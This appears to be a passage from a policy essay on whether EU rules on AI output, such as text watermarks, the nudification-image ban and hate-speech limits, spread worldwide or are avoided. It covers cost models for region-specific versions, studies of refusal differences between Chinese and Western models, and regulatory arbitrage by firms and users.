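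xAI took the opposite course with sexualised images. On 14 January 2026, after the scandal over Grok's pictures of undressed people, its social network X announced two changes. The Grok account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, whoever asked and wherever they were. X would also block users from generating images of real people in such clothing in places where that was illegal. Elon Musk wrote that Grok's limits on nudity in images of imaginary adults would vary with each country's law.

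This policy openly sets different content rules for different regions, but it depends on a working filter. Soon afterwards, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok on photographs of themselves, and in their first round it produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts. The EU's ban on nudification tools now requires xAI's safeguards to work in all 27 member states. A company that relies on a regional block needs both an effective filter and an accurate way to locate users.

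### Bradford's conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book. She argues that EU rules spread through markets when five conditions hold.

1. The market is too large for companies to give up. The EU has about 450 million people.
2. Its officials have the skill and power to enforce the rules.
3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them also meets the others.
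4. The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. EU consumer rules follow the consumer, so a company cannot escape them by moving its headquarters.
5. Companies cannot sensibly divide their product by region, because of law, technology or cost.

The leading AI companies have been unwilling to give up the EU market, and the AI Act applies to them wherever they are based. Enforcement of Article 50 is less certain because the responsible authorities were still building up their capacity, as The Next Web reported in August. The three kinds of AI rule differ most on the last condition and, to a lesser extent, on the third.

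| Rule | Is the EU rule the strictest? | Can a provider divide the product? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on text | Stricter than American law | Yes in its own apps, with difficulty through the API | Mixed, as with Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Ban on nudified images | On most points less strict than Minnesota's | Yes with a filter, no if the safeguard lies in training | One rule worldwide at most general-purpose providers, partly for other reasons |
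| Hate speech and Holocaust denial | Stricter than American law, but it varies among member states | Yes | Provider's own worldwide policy, with regional blocks where necessary |

OpenAI has shown that a provider can mark text in some regions and not others, at least for people who use its own apps. But an American can still email an unmarked ChatGPT answer to a Belgian newspaper. Whether such emails put the provider in breach of the AI Act depends on how the Court of Justice interprets the Act's phrase about output "used in the Union". A broad reading would make it safer for providers to mark all text, which would strengthen the Brussels effect.

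It is hard to block banned images in only one region, because some of the safeguards that the EU recommends, such as cleaning the training data, change the model for everyone unless the provider trains a second one. Providers also have reasons besides EU law to refuse these requests. Minnesota's act is stricter on most points, and few companies want to be known for generating nude images of people without their consent. If every large provider refused these requests everywhere by next year, nobody could tell how much of the change was due to the EU.

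Hate speech is the easiest of the three to handle region by region. Social networks have done this for years. In 2012 Twitter began withholding posts in one country while showing them in others, first using the power against a German neo-Nazi group. An AI provider could do the same by telling its model the user's country, or by running an extra filter on answers to users in Germany. The leading American developers have little need to, because their own rules already forbid hateful content everywhere. *Moody*, the 2024 Supreme Court ruling on content moderation, protects at least some of those moderation choices, although nobody knows how far it extends to a chatbot's answers.

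Bradford's theory also assumes that a company can satisfy every government by obeying the strictest one. That works for chemicals or data security, but it may fail for speech, because one country can punish what another requires. No American law forbids watermarks, so a company that watermarks all its output risks only annoying its customers. But a company that withheld lawful political answers from Americans to satisfy Europe would be doing what the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned against in August 2025. His legal argument had weaknesses, but it gives a cautious company a reason to apply European content rules only in Europe.

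### What a second version is worth

Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €10 billion, €3 billion of it from the EU. Its maximum fine would be €300 million (3%) for breaching the marking duty in Article 50, and €700 million (7%) for breaching the nudification ban in Article 5. Suppose also that a separate European version would cost €20 million a year to build and run, including engineers, extra testing and lawyers.

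Complying in some form is clearly worthwhile if the provider expects the maximum fine. The second version covers its cost if it prevents a 6.7% yearly risk of the Article 50 maximum (20 ÷ 300) or a 2.9% risk of the Article 5 maximum (20 ÷ 700). But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and if the likely fine is a tenth of it, the risks must be 67% and 29% for the second version to cover its cost. A company that looked only at the fines might then risk not marking its output, but authorities can also order a system off the market, which would put the whole €3 billion at risk.

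A large fine does not tell the provider whether to comply in Europe only or everywhere, since both choices avoid most of the risk. One worldwide version is cheaper if

lost sales outside the EU < cost of a second version + extra risk of a fine from dividing the product.

The last term is there because a regional version will miss some European users. Suppose this raises the yearly chance of a maximum fine by two percentage points. The maximum fine for failing to mark output is €300 million, so the added risk has an expected cost of €6 million. If a second version costs €20 million, the provider should mark output worldwide unless doing so would lose it more than €26 million in sales outside the EU. That is 0.37% of the €7 billion it sells there, or about one customer in 270.

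The assumed cost of the second version matters a great deal:

| Yearly cost of a second version | Type of change it might represent | Sales outside the EU that the provider would give up before dividing the product |
|---|---|---|
| €2 million | A watermark switch in its own app | €8 million, or 0.11% |
| €20 million | Filters, tests and legal work for several rules | €26 million, or 0.37% |
| €100 million | A separately trained model | €106 million, or 1.5% |

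OpenAI's survey suggests how easily a provider could exceed the lower limits. If 30% of customers say they would use the product less, and only one in a hundred of those actually leaves, the provider loses 0.3% of its customers, or €21 million on sales of €7 billion. A provider that can cheaply switch watermarks on or off by region should then offer separate versions, and one that would need €20 million of engineering to do so should not. Survey answers are a poor guide to whether people will cancel, particularly if rival products have watermarks too. The provider would also save some computing costs on the customers it lost, so its true limit is a little higher than the table shows.

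The same calculation gives a different result for banned images. A two-percentage-point risk of the maximum Article 5 fine has an expected cost of €14 million, which brings the total cost of dividing the product to €34 million. Most providers earn little from revealing pictures of real people, so refusing them worldwide might cost a few million euros in lost sales, even if the filter also blocked some lawful swimwear pictures. Those providers should refuse everywhere. If a company that sells permissive image tools would lose €100 million by doing so, it has good reason to block by country instead, as xAI has said it does.

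These figures rest on the assumption that the provider cares only about money. A company may also mark everything because it thinks readers deserve to know, or refuse to mark Americans' text because it thinks the EU rule is wrong.

### Do models already differ by country?

Researchers have put the same questions to models from different countries, and to the same models in different languages. Most have compared China with the West, where they could expect the largest differences.

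In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English. Two of the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot, refused about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. The language of the question cannot explain most of the gap between Chinese and other models, because that gap was larger than the one between the two languages within a single model.

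Maarten Buyl and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), looked at opinions instead of refusals. They had 17 models describe some 4,000 political figures from recent history, in English and in Chinese, and then had each model judge whether its own descriptions were favourable. The same model often rated people differently in the two languages, and Western models rated supporters of liberal democracy more favourably than the others did, even when all of them worked in English. This method picks up differences that a count of refusals would miss, but it relies on each model to rate its own descriptions.

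*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a 2025 study by Sander Noels and colleagues, tested 14 models from China, Russia and Western countries in the six official languages of the United Nations. It counted refusals and looked for facts that answers left out. Both occurred in models from every region, mostly in ways tailored to the developer's home audience.

None of these studies can separate the effect of law from the other things that vary with a developer's country. A Chinese company has to obey China's AI rules, which require services to uphold "core socialist values", but it also trains on different text, hires different people to rate answers, and may avoid a subject out of caution when no rule mentions it. Pan and Xu's comparison of languages makes training text a less likely explanation, but a developer can also choose its training data to please the government, in which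 case the data is one way the law affects answers. *Wired*'s comparison of DeepSeek's app with its downloadable model comes closer, because the model was the same in both. It isolates the effect of the app's filter but doesn't show why the company installed it.

The studies provide even less evidence about differences between Europe and the United States, since most Europeans use American models. To find out whether those models respond differently to Europeans and Americans, a researcher would have to keep the model, language and type of account the same and change only the location. She could ask ChatGPT the same English questions from Frankfurt and Dallas on the same day. If it refused 10% of questions in Dallas and 15% in Frankfurt, she would need about 700 questions in each city to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

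A difference between the cities would not prove that a law caused it, because companies also adapt products to local tastes. She could strengthen the case by running the test before and after a law took effect to see whether the gap appeared only afterward. OpenAI's watermark would suit this test because the company has said what it is changing, where and for which law. Approved researchers can apply to use its detector, and could find out how many answers to Europeans carry the mark and how many answers to Americans carry it by mistake.

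## Whether firms or users can avoid the stricter rule

A company that withholds a feature from Europe, or marks text only there, is usually responding to European law rather than avoiding it. Regulatory arbitrage is narrower than responding to a law. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes it as targeting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. For rules on AI output, conduct counts as arbitrage only if the answer to each of three questions is yes.

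1. Did a firm or user move an activity, or restructure it?
2. Was the main reason to come under a lighter rule?
3. Does the activity still serve the same people?

Shortly before the GDPR took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe had a contract with its American parent company instead of its Irish subsidiary. They kept the same service but lost the protection of European privacy law. The legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman uses the change as an example of regulatory arbitrage in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*.

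A company does not avoid the rule by adding a watermark for Europeans, which is compliance, or by leaving the European market, since it then no longer serves the same people. The hardest question is whether a company made a change to avoid the rule, because companies seldom admit that motive. The best evidence is the timing of the change and whether it would make sense without the law.

### Moving the company

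Moving a company's headquarters from Paris to Dubai achieves little, because the AI Act applies to companies that serve the EU market wherever they are based. Its drafters expected attempts to get around it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which classifies forms of "avoision" (a blend of avoidance and evasion), quotes the recital that covers foreign companies in order "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". Pollman's more general explanation for why technology firms do not practise more arbitrage is that laws come bundled with things firms want, in this case European customers.

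Restructuring an activity to fall outside a legal definition is more promising. *Red Teaming AI Policy* gives the example of Workday, a recruitment software company that proposed rules covering only AI that is a "controlling" factor in a decision. Under such rules, Workday could argue that software that only collates signals about a candidate is exempt.

Firms might also try to avoid the rule through Article 50's exception for published text that a person has reviewed. A website that publishes 500 AI-written articles a day might hire one editor to approve them, which would give her about 58 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. If the website hired enough editors to read the articles properly, it would comply with the law and its readers would benefit. If its one editor only clicked a button to approve each article, readers would get the same text and only the website's records would change.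 That would break the law, though a regulator might struggle to prove it.

Companies could also look for the most lenient regulator within the EU. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that some developers will choose whichever country's sandbox (a supervised scheme for testing AI) seems least strict. This matters little for speech rules, because a sandbox is for testing a product, not for running a chatbot with millions of users. Member states also have until August 2027 to set one up.

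### Leaving Europe out

Companies have often launched AI products late in Europe, or not at all. The fullest count is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% of its releases in the EU.

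The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 European and British cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law and especially the rules on training models with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, but they worked from public sources, and their data end before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Delays have also become rarer, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

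Individual cases show why companies' explanations need checking:

| Product | What happened | Reason given or suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Threads, Meta's social network | Reached the EU in December 2023, five months after the United States | Probably privacy law |
| A new ChatGPT feature | Reached the EU late, in October 2024 | The press blamed the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions |
| Siri AI, Apple's new assistant | Apple announced in June 2026 that EU iPhones and iPads would not get it with that year's software | The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law |
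| Gemini Spark, Google's agent | Reached more than 160 countries in July 2026, but not the EU | None |

Euronews (2025) gives the dates for Threads. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) doubted the press's explanation for ChatGPT, because the ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and schools.

According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the Commission rejected all of Apple's proposals, including an 18-month plan for giving rival assistants similar access to its devices. Newsday quoted a Commission spokesman's reply that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products". Both statements can be true, since the DMA allows the launch on a condition that Apple dislikes. Apple still offers Siri AI to Europeans on Macs, whose operating system the Commission has not brought under the DMA's strictest duties. This supports Apple's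 claim that it delayed the launch because of the DMA.

Google has not said why Spark is unavailable in the EU, so the role of EU law is less certain in its case. *Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Spark is also missing from Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. EU law does not apply in those countries, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

None of these companies cited a speech rule as a reason. According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspect companies delay products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. Either way, a withheld launch fails the third question, because Europeans do not get the product.

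The release of Claude 3 Opus comes closer to arbitrage. Anthropic offered it to European developers through its API on the same day as in the United States, but Europeans waited 71 days for the web app. A firm in Madrid could therefore sell a chatbot built on Claude to people who could not yet use Anthropic's own web app, and that firm would deal with them directly. OpenAI's API default for watermarks likewise leaves a duty to its customers. But both companies may have had ordinary commercial reasons for these choices.

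### Waiting for the regulator

A company can also stay where it is, ignore the rule and hope that nobody enforces it. The company still falls under the stricter rule, so this is not arbitrage, but it may be the cheapest way to avoid a duty.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act. By 17 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, 9 of the 27 had named both required types, 12 had done so in part or had a law pending, and 6 had named none. Germany's law still needed parliament's approval. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) cites a slightly different count of eight states with a market surveillance authority, the type that polices products on sale.

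The largest developers gain little from this delay. Since the July 2026 amendments, the AI Office in Brussels has had sole power to supervise most systems that companies build on their own models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. National authorities supervise most systems built on someone else's model. They would usually be responsible for a small firm that turns an open image model into a nudification app, so the enforcement gap is widest for the products that the EU's new ban was meant to stop.

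Such a firm cannot protect itself by registering in a country that has no enforcement authority. An authority in any member state where people can use the app may act against the firm, and the others must do the same if nobody objects in time. The firm avoids enforcement only while every member state either has no authority or has one that is too busy to act.

The AI Office is also short of staff. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a *New York Times* figure cited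 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk 2026). The office is therefore likely to put loss of control and cyberattacks before missing watermarks.

### What users can do

Users have four main ways round a regional rule, and none requires much skill.

A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user in Berlin appear to be in another country, so she may receive that country's version of a chatbot. She does not breach the AI Act by using it privately. The provider's position is less clear. A court could require it to seriously discourage users from doing this, as the Court of Justice required of Google in *Google v. CNIL*, though the provider would not have to block every attempt.

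People can also download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filter or watermark. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that Chinese open models appear less robust and harder for Western regulators to reach. A regulator can penalise a company that releases such a model if the company does business in Europe, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. It then has to act against those who publish illegal output.

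Resellers buy access to a model and resell it, sometimes to people whom the developer would refuse to serve and whose location it cannot see. A reseller may itself have a provider's duties, but a small foreign reseller may have no assets in Europe to seize.

The fourth way is to use a tool that removes watermarks. Edwards points out that Article 50 binds providers of AI systems, not makers of removal tools. Anthropic could suspend a customer for bypassing its protective measures, but she doubts that it would sue and attract more hostility. She also thinks that removal tools don't put Anthropic in breach, because a mark has to be robust only as far as technically feasible. Someone who removes a mark to deceive others takes a greater risk, since consumer authorities could treat the use of the tool as strong evidence of intent.

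How easily people can evade a rule can affect whether it is valid. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court doubted that a federal law on online pornography was constitutional, partly because the law could not reach foreign websites, while a filter on a family's computer could block them. An American challenger can use evidence of easy evasion to argue that a milder measure would work better. A European judge asks only whether the rule helps to achieve its aim, so she can accept more evasion, though widespread evasion would weaken the case for placing a heavy burden on users who obey.

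### Claimants who choose the court

A claimant who wants the stricter speech law can look for a court that applies it. In November 2023 the American group Media Matters reported that advertisements on X were appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued the group in Texas, although Media Matters is based in Washington. The group says that X's companies also sued it in Ireland and Singapore, where the First Amendment does not apply. If X chose those courts for that reason, it met the arbitrage test in reverse, because it sought a stricter law for the same article and the same readers.

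The claimants' motive for choosing a court is less obvious in the AI cases. Campact, the association that Grok falsely described as largely state-funded, is based in Verden but sued in Hamburg. The press judges there have a reputation for favouring claimants, but they also specialise in press law, which is an ordinary reason to choose them. Robby Starbuck sued Google in a Delaware state court, which lets weaker claims proceed than a federal court does. Google is a Delaware company, and a defendant sued in its home state usually cannot move such a case to a federal court. But a company's home state is also an ordinary place to sue it.

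Legislators have made it harder for plaintiffs to take advantage of a country with stricter speech law. The SPEECH Act blocks many foreign libel judgments in the United States. Since 2014 English courts have refused to hear a defamation case against somebody who lives abroad unless England is clearly the most appropriate place for it. A 2024 EU directive against abusive lawsuits over speech on public matters lets European courts refuse to enforce foreign judgments in such cases. These laws protect a blogger better than they protect an AI company with revenue in Europe.

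### Differences between American states

People in the United States can also avoid a state's rule by crossing its border, or by appearing to. The First Amendment limits how far state laws can diverge, since no state may punish a viewpoint that another protects. Nothing similarly limits the gap between American and European law.

| Rule | Gap between American states | Gap between the United States and the EU |
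|---|---|---|
| Nudification tools | Wide: Minnesota can seek $500,000 per use, while most states target the person who makes or shares the image | Moderate: federal law punishes publishing the image, while the EU bans the tools |
| Election deepfakes | Wide: a crime in Minnesota, while a court struck down California's ban | Moderate: no general federal rule, while the EU requires a label |
| Marks on AI text | Small: California's marking law leaves text out | Wide: compulsory in the EU |
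| Holocaust denial | None: protected everywhere | Wide: a crime in Germany and France, among others |

For nudification tools, then, the gap between neighbouring states can be larger than the one across the Atlantic.

Litigation can also leave companies in the same state under different rules. The Eighth Circuit has suspended Minnesota's nudification ban during the appeal in *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, according to AI Challenge Watch. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a federal judge's order should generally protect only the parties who sued. If the suspension covers only xAI, the company can for now offer a feature in Minnesota that the state could penalise its rivals for offering. A company that wins such an order gets the lighter rule for the same customers without restructuring.

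### What would show arbitrage on a large scale

There is good evidence that age checks for pornography lead users to look for ways around them. When American states began to require the checks, the owner of Pornhub blocked visitors from most of those states rather than check their ages. David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states with and without such laws, and found that searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that had not complied rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The comparison between states makes it likely that the laws caused the shift, but the study measured searches rather than visits, so it doesn't show how many people got round the law.

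A similar study of AI would need figures from before and after a rule took effect, for a place that it covers and one that it does not. Suppose the share of ChatGPT accounts with a European billing address that connected from outside Europe rose from 3% to 5% after OpenAI began marking text there. Suppose the share of Canadian accounts connecting from abroad rose from 3% to 3.5% over the same period. If the Canadian rise is used to estimate the effect of travel and general trends, 1.5 percentage points of the European rise would remain unexplained. Among the 159.1 million EU users OpenAI reported for its search function, that would be about 2.4 million people.

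To detect arbitrage by companies, a researcher would track changes in terms of service, in the legal entity that offers a product, and in the features available in each country. Release dates are public, and the Centre for the Governance of AI has collected data on them. Arbitrage by users is harder to measure, because only providers can match billing addresses to connections, and they have little reason to publish the results. The DSA gives approved researchers a right to request internal data from the largest services to study systemic risks in the EU. ChatGPT's extra duties under that law begin in January 2027, so an approved researcher could then ask OpenAI how many Europeans avoid its watermark.
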